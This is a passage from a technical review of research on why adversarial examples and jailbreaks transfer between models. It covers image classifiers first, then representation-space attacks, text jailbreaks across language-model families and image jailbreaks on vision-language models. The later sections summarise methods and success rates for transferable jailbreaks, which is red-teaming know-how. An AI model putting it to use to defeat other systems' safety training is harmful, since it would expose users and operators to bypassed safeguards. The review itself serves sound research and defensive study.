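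c = 1/√((1 + σ_S²)(1 + σ_T²))

With σ_T = 1, lowering σ_S from 3 to 0.5 raises c from 0.22 to 0.63, although the target has not changed.

The 2018 experiments used MNIST 8s and 9s. The researchers trained a strongly and a weakly regularised model with each of several learning algorithms, from linear classifiers to small neural networks. The target models were trained on 5,900 images and the source models on 5,900 others. Strong regularisation gave the targets smaller gradients and made them harder to fool. It also lowered the variability of the sources, and adversarial examples crafted on them transferred better on average, even when the sources were trained on only a fifth of their images.

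Gradient alignment correlated significantly with the similarity between the perturbations computed on the source and on the target. This is nearly a tautology, since the best perturbation against a linear classifier is its rescaled gradient. Alignment also correlated significantly with the ratio of the target's error under the transferred attack to its error under a direct attack, and this correlation is a real test of the derivation. The main findings also held on the Android programs in DREBIN, where the attack could add up to 30 features to each malicious program.

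Random forests do not fit the formula. A forest's output changes only when an input crosses a threshold, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and the formula predicts no damage. Yet on MNIST, small perturbations from most of the other models fooled the forests. In one tree, the decision depended on whether one pixel exceeded 0.002, and the attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. An attack that changes nearly every pixel will cross a threshold like this on most paths through the trees. On DREBIN, where the attack changed only a few features, the forests were much more resistant.

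None of this favours any one of the three accounts, because each could explain why gradients align. The formula also applies only to steps short enough that the gradient stays nearly constant. In 2016, for example, Liu and colleagues found that single large steps transferred well between ImageNet networks whose gradients were nearly perpendicular.

### Training that makes gradients disagree

Frosst, Papernot and Hinton (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving Representations with the Soft Nearest Neighbor Loss*, altered how networks arrange the classes in their hidden layers. For a batch of b inputs with representations xᵢ, the soft nearest neighbour loss is

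−(1/b) Σᵢ log( Σⱼ exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²/T) / Σₖ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖²/T) )

where j runs over the other inputs of the same class as i, k runs over all the other inputs, and T sets how much distant points count. The loss is low when inputs lie close to others of their own class. Frosst and colleagues trained networks to raise it in the hidden layers while still classifying correctly, so that the classes became entangled there. Accuracy did not suffer. On MNIST, the average rose from 98.82% to 99.16%.

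They then computed the gradients that FGSM follows towards one chosen class and plotted them in two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that places similar vectors near each other. The gradients of two ordinary networks formed shared clusters, but the clusters did not match when one or both networks had entangled representations. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photos, adversarial examples also transferred less to the entangled networks.

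The first-order argument predicts this if alignment fell. However, the only evidence that it fell comes from t-SNE plots, which can distort distances, and Frosst and colleagues report no cosines. If the plots are right, they count against the idea that any accurate network must end up with similar adversarial directions. They also fit poorly with explanations that rely on broadly similar representations, since two networks trained towards the same kind of class structure had gradients that pointed in different directions.

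### Treating the source as more linear

If networks share adversarial directions because they behave like linear classifiers, an attack should transfer better from a more linear source. *Backpropagating Linearly Improves Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2020) tested this by removing the ReLUs from the last two blocks of a VGG-19 trained on CIFAR-10. With an iterated attack that changed each pixel by at most 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, the success rate on a wide ResNet rose from 64.3% to 76.7%. Further training of the altered source raised it to 91.4%.

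Removing ReLUs also reduces accuracy, which can make the source's gradients less like the target's. Without further training, the altered source lowered the success of one-step attacks on the wide ResNet from 39.5% to 28.7%. Guo and colleagues therefore left the network's predictions unchanged and altered only the gradient. A ReLU normally passes a gradient back only through the units that were active for the image. For two layers with weights W₁ and W₂, the gradient contains the product W₁MW₂, where M is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active unit and a 0 for each inactive one. Their method, linear backpropagation, omits M. It raised the iterated attack's success on the wide ResNet to 91.6%. On ImageNet, with ResNet-50 as the source and a limit of 0.05, it raised average success on five other networks from 38.6% to 75.5%.

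Guo and colleagues regard the linearity hypothesis as partly verified. Their results show that nonlinear details of the source's gradient hinder transfer. But M depends on which units a particular image activates in one particular network, so omitting it would remove some source-specific detail whether or not the target is nearly linear. The experiments also did not vary the target's linearity or measure how a shift between class means moves the target's representation, which is the subject of Tramèr and colleagues' theorem.

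### Slightly robust source models

The non-robust features account predicts that transfer from an adversarially trained source should first rise and then fall as the amount of adversarial training increases. A little training should make the source network drop its most fragile features, which may be unique to it, but further training should also make it drop brittle features that ordinary targets use.

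Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) found this pattern on ImageNet in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*. They used ResNet-50 sources trained against perturbations of various lengths and ran targeted attacks on 1,000 images, with a limit of 16/255 per pixel. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a training length of 0.1 corresponds to a root-mean-square change of only about 0.07 on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

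They also measured whether features transferred. They took pairs of unrelated images and altered one image in each pair until the source model gave both nearly the same representation. They then computed the cosine between the target model's representations of the altered image and the other image. The table gives both results for five targets, including CLIP, a transformer trained to match images with captions.

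| Target | Chosen label: ordinary source | Chosen label: source trained at 0.1 | Chosen label: source trained at 1 | Cosine for the same three sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 40.0% | 78.8% | 62.4% | 0.33, 0.53, 0.49 |
| ResNet-50 v2 | 15.3% | 64.5% | 59.5% | 0.28, 0.50, 0.48 |
| DenseNet-121 | 77.9% | 84.0% | 67.0% | 0.67, 0.73, 0.68 |
| Vision transformer | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% | 0.07, 0.20, 0.20 |
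| CLIP | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% | 0.53, 0.59, 0.61 |

Using a slightly robust source raised both the success rate and the cosine for every target, but at a training length of 5 the cosine fell again for all of them. Cosine values are not comparable between targets. With the ordinary source, CLIP's cosine is higher than VGG-16's, although hardly any attack produced the chosen label on CLIP. CLIP therefore probably gives fairly similar representations even to unrelated images.

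Springer and colleagues conclude that ordinary networks may share few features, and that attacks transfer between them through a slight overlap or a few very vulnerable features. This would weaken the claim that networks trained on similar data learn much the same non-robust features. But an attack needs only a change to the input that fools the source model, and it tends to find the easiest one. An ordinary network has many fragile responses of its own, and the attack may exploit those even if the network also shares features with the target. Slight adversarial training removes these fragile responses, so it could improve transfer without adding any shared features.

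### Smoothness against gradient similarity

*Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) offers a rival explanation for the same pattern, based on gradient alignment and smoothness, which change at different rates, rather than on features. The paper measures smoothness by the largest eigenvalue of the loss's matrix of second derivatives with respect to the input. This eigenvalue is the greatest rate at which the gradient changes as the input moves, so a low value means a smooth loss. The paper also adapts a theorem that gives a lower limit on the transfer rate. This limit rises as the source becomes smoother and the gradients more similar, but it may lie far below the actual rate because it uses the worst alignment at any input.

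In one set of experiments, a small amount of adversarial training made the source model much smoother and its gradients only slightly less similar to the target models' gradients. With more adversarial training, smoothness hardly improved further, while gradient similarity kept falling. Transfer rose and then fell, as the two properties together would predict.

Other training methods change the two properties in different combinations. Label smoothing spreads part of each label's probability over the wrong classes, and CutMix pastes a patch of one training image into another. An input-gradient penalty directly discourages large gradients. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) trains a network to keep its loss low even when its weights shift slightly. The last two columns of the table give the success rate of untargeted PGD with a perturbation limit of 8/255, averaged over the four target models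 in each dataset. ImageNette is a ten-class part of ImageNet.

| Training of the source | Smoothness | Gradient similarity | CIFAR-10 | ImageNette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | – | 81% | 27% |
| Adversarial | Higher | Lower | 87% | 58% |
| Strong label smoothing | Higher | Much lower | 53% | 9% |
| Strong CutMix | Erratic, mostly lower on CIFAR-10 | Much lower | 19% | 8% |
| Input-gradient penalty | Much higher | Mixed | 95% | 68% |
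| SAM | Somewhat higher | Higher | 97% | 52% |

Label smoothing made the source models smoother, but their adversarial examples transferred worse, so smoothness alone is not enough for good transfer. On CIFAR-10, adversarial examples from models trained with SAM transferred better than those from models trained with an input-gradient penalty, even though the SAM models were less smooth. On ImageNette, the SAM examples transferred worse. These findings qualify the 2018 advice of Demontis and colleagues to prefer strongly regularised source models.

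Zhang and colleagues also make the feature explanation harder to defend. If slightly robust networks shared more features with every target, their gradients should align better with the targets' gradients, but alignment fell. However, alignment at the original image may be a poor measure of what a many-step attack eventually changes. The two studies also used different datasets for most of their tests, so their results do not yet conflict directly.

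### Early stopping and the feature explanation

Adversarial examples made on a partly trained model often transfer better than those made on a fully trained one. Several researchers had attributed this to networks learning robust features before brittle ones. Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon confirmed the effect in *Going Further* (2023) but disputed that explanation.

Gubri and colleagues tested whether transfer declines late in training because non-robust features displace robust ones. They trained one ResNet-50 source on each of two altered CIFAR-10 datasets from Ilyas and colleagues, one containing mostly robust features and the other mostly non-robust features. If the explanation were right, they expected transfer to keep rising for the source trained on non-robust data, and to fall for the other once it had learned the basics. Instead, transfer from both peaked around epochs 50 and 100 of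 150 and then declined, as it did with the original data. They also tested the reverse, and a source trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 transferred best at the same stage to targets trained on either robust or non-robust data.

The peaks came just after a cut in the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. The standard schedule divides the rate by ten at epochs 50 and 100, and for all nine ordinary targets the best source came from epochs 51 to 55. When the researchers moved the cut to epoch 75, 100 or 125, the peak moved with it. Without any cut, transfer levelled off. Guo and colleagues had similarly found in 2020 that adversarial examples from their altered VGG-19 transferred best just after a cut in the learning rate.

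At each cut, the loss also became much flatter, meaning less sensitive to small changes in the weights, and it slowly sharpened again as transfer declined. Models trained explicitly to keep the loss flat were better sources than early-stopped models, by up to 47 percentage points. Flatness with respect to the weights differs from smoothness with respect to the input, though, and Zhang and colleagues found that regularizing for one improves the other only weakly and unreliably.

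This is strong evidence against the simple version of the feature explanation, in which the balance between robust and non-robust features determines when to stop training. It is weaker evidence against a graded version, because the features in the non-robust dataset may not be equally brittle, and a network could learn the less brittle ones first there too. To exclude this, Gubri and colleagues would have to measure how brittle the learned features are at each epoch. The noise model above provides another possible explanation. Large training steps leave random variation in the weights, cutting the learning rate reduces it, and long training afterwards fits details of one training set. The source's random part would then be smallest just after the cut.

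### Fine-tuning a source to agree with another model

Training a source model to agree with a second model is an alternative to making it generally smoother, and should favour the features the two models share. In *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Model Alignment*, Ma, Farahmand and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned each ImageNet source for one epoch to reproduce the class probabilities of an independently trained second model. They then ran PGD with a perturbation limit of 4/255, counting only images that both source and target classified correctly and on which the attack fooled the source.

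After a ResNet-50 learned to agree with a smaller ResNet-18, the transfer rate of its adversarial examples rose from 44.5% to 79.8% on ResNet-18 and from 43.5% to 67.9% on VGG-19. The average alignment between its gradients and those of the model it learned to agree with also rose, from 0.043 to 0.096. These results seem to support explanations based on common features.

Crossing two architectures gives a sharper test. If agreement matters because the source takes on the second model's features, transfer rates should rise most on targets with the second model's architecture. The table shows the transfer rate before fine-tuning and the change in percentage points afterwards.

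| Source | Second model | To ResNet-50 | To the vision transformer ViT-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 | 61.5%, +9.9 | 18.9%, +0.4 |
| ResNet-50 | ViT-B | 61.5%, −19.4 | 18.9%, −1.1 |
| ViT-B | ResNet-50 | 19.7%, +12.9 | 51.3%, +29.2 |
| ViT-B | ViT-B | 19.7%, +2.0 | 51.3%, +21.9 |

ResNet-50 was the better second model for both sources and both targets, including ViT-B, so something about the second model itself seems to matter more than its similarity to the target. Ma and colleagues suggest that transformers may be easier to align with convolutional networks than the other way round. Another possible explanation is that they trained the transformers with label smoothing, CutMix and a related method called Mixup, but trained the convolutional networks without CutMix or Mixup. These methods produced poor sources in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, and a source that copies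 a transformer's probabilities may inherit the same weakness.

Fine-tuning also smoothed the source's loss. For the ResNet-50 that learned from ResNet-18, the average gradient length fell from 0.056 to 0.032 and the largest eigenvalue from 4.16 to 1.25. The improved transfer could come from this smoothing as well as from better agreement. Zhang and colleagues' experiments with label smoothing show that soft labels and a smoother loss do not guarantee better transfer, so the second model's probabilities probably contribute something more. A control that smoothed the source equally without a second model would show how much they contribute.

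The same figures help to explain why gradient alignment at the original image predicts transfer so poorly on ImageNet. In the most curved direction, a gradient of length 0.056 that changes at a rate of 4.16 changes by its own length over a distance of about 0.013. A perturbation of 4/255 per pixel value can have a length of about 6. The first-order formula therefore stops applying long before the attack ends, and the gradients later in the attack need not resemble those at the start.

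### Similarity of representations in recent studies

Studies from 2025 and 2026 tested whether a general measure of similarity between two models' representations predicts transfer, as the linear feature correlation account would suggest, with mixed results. *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* found no consistent relation between CKA similarity and transfer among image networks. DenseNets were the least similar to other networks, yet the more complex networks were also more vulnerable to some transferred attacks. Averaging similarity over layers may have hidden a relation, because the networks were most alike in their early layers, diverged in the middle and converged somewhat near the output.

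*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) proposes that jailbreaks transfer between language models that represent prompts similarly. To measure similarity, it lists the k nearest neighbours of each prompt in each model's representation, then divides the number of neighbours the two lists share by the number of distinct neighbours across both. If two lists of ten share five prompts, the score is 5/15, or one third. The measure can compare representations with different numbers of dimensions and does not assume that they are linearly related.

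Wertheizer and colleagues (2026) found that greater similarity between models was associated with more transfer within model families but less across them. This held even when they measured similarity by comparing how two models rank pairs of prompts by similarity, or how far each model separates harmful from harmless prompts.

CKA and the overlap of neighbour lists, like R², can be high even when two models respond differently to a small change in one input. Gupta and colleagues did find in 2025 that representation-space attacks transfer between models with very similar internal geometry, but they describe their similarity measures as heuristics that have not been proven sufficient to predict transfer.

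### Near-identical features on MNIST and different mistakes on harder data

Wiedeman and Wang's MNIST networks had nearly the same features up to an affine map, whereas Waseda and colleagues found that even near-identical networks made different mistakes on CIFAR-10 and STL-10, in around 20% of cases for one attack on STL-10. These results seem to conflict, but networks with similar representations may still respond differently to the same input.

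Results from Katzir and Elovici (2021) don't support task difficulty as an explanation for the difference. If a few simple features were enough to read digits, while photographs allowed many different solutions, networks should make the same mistakes more often on digits. In their experiments, the target made the same mistake as the source on about a quarter of the transferred examples on MNIST, the easier task, and on almost two thirds on CIFAR-10. Their attack used minimal perturbations and the architectures differed between datasets, so these results don't rule out an effect of difficulty.

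The measures also differ, and a calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that two wrong classes compete for each altered image, and that each network picks the one with the higher score. Let the difference between these two scores have mean zero and follow a joint normal distribution in the two networks, with correlation ρ. They then pick different classes in a share of cases equal to

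arccos(ρ)/π

An R² of 0.975 means ρ = 0.987, which gives a share of 5%. Two models can therefore have near-identical features, in Wiedeman and Wang's sense, and still make some different mistakes. A share of 20% would require ρ = 0.81, or an R² of only 0.65.

The average R² on STL-10 could still be higher, because an average over many features of ordinary images mostly depends on whatever varies most in the data. A choice between two wrong classes depends on one difference between scores, on images that an attack has pushed in an unusual direction. R² may be much lower for that difference than for the whole representation. Uncentred features may also have inflated Wiedeman and Wang's figure.

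The difference in measures is the better explanation so far, because it would produce the conflict even if the networks were equally similar on both tasks. The two studies differ in data, architecture and measure, so we don't yet know how much task difficulty contributes. Computing R² and counting different mistakes on the same pairs of networks, for both digits and photographs, would separate the effect of the measure from that of difficulty.

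### Predictions and outcomes

The table sets each property against the prediction that it tests.

| Property measured or altered | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient alignment | First-order argument: more alignment, more transfer | Held for small models on MNIST and DREBIN; a poor guide at the original image on ImageNet |
| Size of the target's gradient | First-order argument: a larger gradient makes the target easier to fool | Held within a learning algorithm, not between algorithms |
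| Variability of the source's loss | Stable sources transfer better | Held on average in 2018 |
| Entangled representations | If gradients disagree, transfer falls | Gradients appeared to disagree and transfer fell, but without measured cosines |
| Linear backpropagation | Linearity hypothesis: more transfer | Large rise, though the target's linearity did not vary |
| Slight robustness of the source | Non-robust features: transfer rises, then falls | Held, but smoothness and alignment together predict the same curve |
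| Early stopping | Non-robust features: opposite trends for sources trained on robust and non-robust data | The same trend for both |
| Smoothness of the source | Smoother sources transfer better | Often held, but failed for label smoothing |
| Agreement with a second model | Common features: largest gains on targets of the second model's type | ResNet-50 was the better second model even for attacks on ViT-B |
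| Similarity of representations | Linear feature correlation: more similarity, more transfer | No consistent relation for image networks; positive within language-model families and negative across them |

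## Whether misaligned representations can explain failures of attacks on inputs

Studies that compared models' representations found no consistent link with transfer. Gupta and colleagues offered a possible reason in 2025. They argue that attacks on inputs generally transfer because every model receives the same pixels or words, whereas attacks added inside a network transfer only if both networks arrange their representations in the same way. On this view, Tramèr and colleagues, Waseda and colleagues, and Wiedeman and Wang were wrong to attribute failed input attacks to differences inside the networks.

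Whether an attack is a data-space attack depends on where the attacker adds the perturbation. In 2019, *Feature Space Perturbations Yield More Transferable Adversarial Examples* described an attack that changes an image's pixels to bring its representation closer to that of another image. The attack beat competition-winning methods by over 30% on measures of targeted success. It uses the source model's representation to find the perturbation, but it is a data-space attack because the target model still receives an image as input.

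### One function in two coordinate systems

The argument of Gupta and colleagues starts from a source network f(x) = w · φ(x), whose representation has H dimensions. Any invertible matrix Q gives a second network with

φ′(x) = Q⁻¹φ(x)  and  w′ = Qᵀw

The second network's score is (Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w · φ(x), so the two networks give the same score to every input. Any data-space attack that fools one network therefore also fools the other.

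A perturbation δ added to the representation changes the source's score by w · δ and the second network's score by w′ · δ = w · Qδ. The two scores change by the same amount only if w · Qδ = w · δ.

To find out how much harm usually carries over, Gupta and colleagues let Q be a random rotation. The most harmful δ of a given length points along w. With θ = w/‖w‖, the harm to the second network divided by the harm to the first is

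c = θ · Qθ

This transfer ratio is the cosine between the two readouts, so it plays the role of c in the example of two linear classifiers. Since Qθ is equally likely to point in any direction, c behaves like one coordinate of a random vector of length 1. The squares of the H coordinates add up to 1, so c² averages 1/H. For H = 4096, the average size of c is about 0.012, and the chance that it exceeds 0.1 in size is less than three in a billion. If c is positive and of average size, an attack needs to be about 80 times as long to do the same harm to the second network. In half of all cases c is negative, and the attack pushes the second network in the opposite direction.

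Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks may differ by more than a rotation. Rotations are also not always available. A ReLU acts on each hidden unit separately, so rotating a ReLU layer usually changes what the network computes, whereas reordering its units does not. If the readout's weights have mean m and standard deviation s, a random reordering gives an average transfer ratio of

m²/(m² + s²)

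The ratio again averages 0 if the weights average 0, but if m equals s, half the harm transfers on average. The proof's near-zero figure therefore depends on how the networks differ.

### Image classifiers

Gupta and colleagues then attacked ten ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, at the input and at inner layers. The attacks were universal, meaning one perturbation had to work on many images. Pixel perturbations fooled the other networks about as often as they fooled the source network, or slightly less often. Perturbations at inner layers fooled the source network but were ineffective on the others, even though all ten had the same architecture. A 2026 revision, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, reports that representation-space attacks also fail to transfer between ImageNet classifiers.

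These networks did not compute identical functions, so the experiments cover a case that the proof does not. Perturbation sizes cannot be compared directly across layers, because activations can be much larger or smaller than pixel values. A fair comparison is between the source and the targets at the same layer, where the contrast is clear.

The high transfer of the pixel attacks is harder to generalise. A perturbation that must work on many images cannot exploit the details of one image, which probably helps it to transfer. Attacks also transfer more easily between networks of the same design trained on the same dataset than between networks of different designs. In the benchmark of Wang, Ge and colleagues, for example, an iterated attack computed separately for each image rarely transferred from ResNet-50 to a vision transformer.

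### Language models and their fine-tuned variants

Gupta and colleagues attacked language models by optimising vectors added to the input alongside the word embeddings. A vector fits only models of the same width, so they grouped the eight independently developed models they tested into those with 2,048, 4,096 and 5,120 dimensions. Jailbreaks optimised on one model were overwhelmingly ineffective on the others. Depending on the random seed, they also often failed on the model they were optimised on, and Gupta and colleagues say this instability limits their conclusions.

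Jailbreaks did transfer between closely related models. The researchers fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on three datasets and saved four versions from each, which made 13 models including the original. Many jailbreaks computed on one of these models succeeded equally often on the others.

To compare the models' internal geometry, they ran 100 text samples through each model, computed the cosine similarity between the two models' representations of each sample, and averaged the results. They also computed centred kernel alignment (CKA).

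| Pairs of models | Average cosine | CKA | Transfer of representation-space attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned variants | above 0.9 | above 0.99 | Consistent |
| Independent models | below 0.05 | from about 0.4 to 0.99 | Almost none |

The average cosine separates the two groups, but CKA does not, since some independent pairs scored almost as high as the fine-tuned variants.

Text attacks show a related pattern among fine-tuned models. In *One Leak Away* (2025), classifiers used a pretrained model's internal representations to predict whether a jailbreak would work on a fine-tuned variant absent from their training data. For variants of Llama 2, the predictions were correct about 75% of the time. Fine-tuning apparently preserves much of the structure that matters for these attacks.

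### What a high CKA score can mean

Let the rows of the matrices A and B be the two networks' representations of n inputs. The tables that CKA compares are K = AAᵀ and L = BBᵀ, which hold the dot products between every pair of inputs:

CKA = Tr(KL)/√(Tr(KK) · Tr(LL))

Tr(KL) is the sum of the products of matching entries in K and L. Standard centred kernel alignment (CKA) first centres each feature by subtracting its mean. The formula that Gupta and colleagues print omits this step.

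This omission can change the score greatly. Suppose a and b are unrelated features, each +1 or −1 equally often, and one network represents an input as (3, a) while another represents it as (3, b). The representations share only a constant. Centred CKA is 0, but the printed formula gives 81/82, or 0.99. *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment* (2012) had already shown that the uncentred version can mislead. On one classification task, it correlated negatively with accuracy, whereas a good measure should have a strong positive correlation.

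A small sample can also inflate the score. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, discuss an approximation for matrices of unrelated random numbers. When both have n rows and H columns, it reduces to

H/(H + n + 1)

For 100 samples and 4,096 dimensions, the result is 0.976. Real representations vary mainly in fewer directions, which lowers the figure. Some independent pairs scored only about 0.4. But a score of 0.99 from 100 samples is still weak evidence that two models are similar. Murphy and colleagues recommend a debiased version of CKA, which stayed near zero for random data in their tests.

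Independent models may therefore have high CKA scores because their representations are similar but in different coordinates, in which case the proof implies that attacks will fail, or the scores may be artefacts. Either way, CKA alone is not enough to predict whether a representation-space attack transfers.

### Linear correlation and shared coordinates

Researchers use "alignment" for two properties. Two networks' representations can be linearly correlated, so that regression predicts one from the other, or they can share coordinates, so that the same vector means the same thing in both networks.

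R², the measure in Wiedeman and Wang's account, can be 1 even when the cosine between two representations is 0. Suppose one network represents an input as (a, b) and another represents it as (−b, a), which is the same vector rotated by 90 degrees. Regression recovers the second representation exactly from the first, so R² is 1. But the dot product of the two vectors is −ab + ab = 0 for every input, so their cosine is always 0.

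If both networks output the score a, the first has the readout (1, 0) and the second has (0, 1). When a = 1, subtracting 2 from the first coordinate of each network's representation changes the first network's score from 1 to −1 and leaves the second network's score at 1. But changing a in the input changes both scores.

The table compares the measures for this pair and two others.

| Two representations | R² | CKA | CKA without centring | Average cosine |
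|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a, b) and (−b, a) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (a, b) and (10a, b) | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| (3, a) and (3, b) | 0 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

The last row shows that even a high average cosine can come from a shared constant.

Shared coordinates do not guarantee that a representation-space attack transfers, either. The harm to the target, w′ · δ, depends on the target's readout and not on φ′. Suppose two networks both represent inputs as (a, b), where a and b agree on all ordinary data, but one network reads only a and the other only b. Every measure in the table is then 1, but an attack on the first coordinate fools only the first network. Gupta and colleagues describe geometric alignment as sufficient for transfer, but this is true only if the layers after the attacked one also respond alike.

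Linear correlation helps someone who knows the map between the two representations. In the proof, replacing δ with Q⁻¹δ changes the second network's score by w′ · Q⁻¹δ = w · δ, the same amount by which δ changed the first network's score. Work on steering vectors, which are added to a model's representation to change its behaviour, suggests that such translation is practical. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) fitted a linear map between Llama 3 models and used it to transfer steering vectors from models with one and three billion parameters to one with eight billion. In most cases, the translated vectors had similar effects to the originals. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) used a learned affine map to transfer steering vectors from small models to larger ones in the same family. Models of different widths have no coordinates in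 common, so a vector from one could not be added to the other without translation.

The same distinction affects Gupta and colleagues' suggestion that a single representation-space attack might one day work on many models, because models' representations may converge as the models grow. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) also discusses this idea, called the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, and measures convergence by the overlap of nearest neighbours. Rotating a representation doesn't change this overlap, so models could converge completely by this measure while their coordinates remained unrelated. Attacks would then still need to be translated between models.

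Papers also disagree about whether models represent images and text alike. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) tests for alignment by constructing an image whose representation points in the same direction as that of a word, such as "Jupiter", and checking whether another model recognises the object. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) attributes errors in vision-language models to persistent misalignment.

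### Images given to vision-language models

Gupta and colleagues studied vision-language models, which answer questions about images. In the models they used, a vision encoder turns the image into features, and a small network called a projector converts the features into vectors that a language model can process.

*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine et al., 2025) tested more than 40 vision-language models. Image jailbreaks always worked on the source models they were made to attack but almost never on other target models, even when source and target had the same vision encoder or the same language model. Attacking eight models at once did not improve transfer. Jailbreaks transferred partially between models that started from identical weights and differed only in some extra training data. On these targets, a score for harmful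 and helpful answers rose from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the source. Jailbreaks did not transfer between models that started identically but went through different training stages.

Gupta and colleagues argue that image attacks on these models fail to transfer because they are effectively representation-space attacks, and each projector produces its own kind of vector. Text jailbreaks did transfer between models of this kind. Representations of ordinary images differed greatly between models just after the projector but were very similar in the last layer when the models shared a language model. Attacks that directly perturbed the projector's output transferred.

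By the original definition, however, a change to an image's pixels is a data-space attack. If any failed input attack can count as a representation-space attack, no result could contradict the claim that data-space attacks transfer. The 2026 revision bases the distinction on how inputs enter a model. It says that text passes through a shared tokenizer, which splits it into standard units, while images pass through projectors that each model learns separately. But image classifiers also process pixels through separately learned layers, and many attacks transfer between these classifiers. Families of language models also often use different tokenizers, and each model learns its own vectors for the resulting units. The criterion does not yet explain why the projector should matter so much more than these differences.

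The successful attacks on the projector's output also fit poorly with the 2025 abstract's claim that transfer depends on alignment in the space just after the projector, because Gupta and colleagues found no pair of models with similar representations there. A simpler explanation is that the attacks bypassed the projector and depended mainly on how the language model responded to the vectors. Two models with the same language model should respond similarly to the same vectors, even if their projectors represent ordinary images differently.

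Later work suggests that image attacks on vision-language models can transfer. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) attributes earlier failures to perturbations that overfit a single source model, and presents a method meant to avoid this. Overfitting to one model cannot fully explain the failures, because Schaeffer and colleagues found no improvement with eight source models. In *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a single perturbation to steer many images towards a chosen target. On images that the attack had not used, they report success rates 23.7% higher on GPT-4o and 19.9% higher on Gemini 2.0 than those of the best earlier universal method.

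These results do not directly contradict the earlier failures, since steering a model's description of an image is a different task from making it comply with harmful requests. Gupta and colleagues had already noted that successful studies often had narrower goals, and that nobody knew which difference between the studies was decisive. But if the same kind of image attack transfers for some goals and not others, the projector alone cannot determine whether an attack transfers.

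### Networks that compute different functions

The proof cannot explain why any attack on inputs fails to transfer, because it assumes that the two networks give the same output on every input. When an input fools only one network, their outputs differ. The proof does show that a change of coordinates inside the network cannot by itself cause the failure.

The three earlier accounts don't depend on how the internal coordinates are rotated. Gradient alignment stays the same because the second network's input gradient, (Q⁻¹J)ᵀQᵀw = Jᵀw, equals the first's. In Wiedeman and Wang's account, R² is 1 for any invertible Q, so the account correctly predicts perfect transfer. Ilyas and colleagues define non-robust features as functions of the input, without reference to internal coordinates.

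Pseudo-linearity also survives a rotation, but not every invertible change. Suppose a network has the readout (1, 0) and half the difference between its class means is also (1, 0). A shift moves the representation of each positive input by (−1.2, 1.2) and that of each negative input by the opposite amount. The movement towards the other class is 1.2, which meets the condition of Tramèr and colleagues. If we then add the first coordinate to the second, the readout stays at (1, 0) and the function does not change, but half the difference between the class means becomes (1, 1), and the movement of a positive input becomes (−1.2, 0). Its component towards the other class is now 0.6, so the condition fails, although the shift lowers the signed score by 1.2 in both networks. Failing the condition is therefore weak evidence about whether an input attack will transfer. This is consistent with the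 theorem, which needs the condition only to be sufficient.

Gupta and colleagues also make the misleading remark that most of this earlier work investigated failed data-space transfer. The description is especially misleading for Tramèr and colleagues, whose 2017 study mainly examined why adversarial examples transfer and turned to the limits of transfer only at the end. Waseda and colleagues, and Wiedeman and Wang, also studied both successful and failed transfer, and all of them tried to explain the two by the same properties.

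### Internal geometry and attacks on text

Evidence from language models also counts against the idea that internal geometry matters mainly for representation-space attacks. Angell and colleagues tested 33 types of text jailbreak, each on 313 harmful requests, with 20 models from three families. For each pair of models, they measured how well an attack's strength on the source predicted its success on the target, and averaged the two directions. Attack strength predicted success well for every pair with very similar representations, but also for some dissimilar pairs. They plot 380 pairs, but only 190 are distinct because of the averaging. Among the largest models, representation similarity was more tightly related to how well strength predicted success.

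Researchers also increased the similarity between two models' representations by training one model to imitate the other's answers to harmless requests. In one case, the similarity score rose from 0.28 to 0.42. More jailbreaks transferred after this training. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, but imitation also makes the models' answers more alike, so the experiment cannot show which change increased transfer.

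Transfer also depends on the kind of input attack. In the 2026 version of the study, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, prompts that asked the model to adopt a persona transferred far more often than prompts written in a cipher. Both kinds reach every model as text, so a shared input space does not by itself make an attack transfer.

In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) examined how text attacks move a prompt's representation inside the target model. They took the difference between the model's average representations of harmful and harmless prompts as a reference direction, and split the movement into parts along and perpendicular to it, much as Tramèr and colleagues split the effect of a shift between class means. Across four models, successful transfer was mainly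 associated with strong movement away from the harmful side. Perpendicular movement had a smaller effect, which varied between models. Similarity in meaning between two prompts only weakly predicted whether an attack made for one would work on the other.

Transfer also depended on direction, with attacks computed on Llama 3.2 working better on Qwen 2.5 than the reverse. As Katzir and Elovici had pointed out for image classifiers, a symmetric measure of similarity cannot explain such a difference. Ball and colleagues describe Llama 3.2 as the more strongly aligned of the two, meaning trained to refuse harmful requests, and it was also the harder one to jailbreak with attacks computed on the same model.
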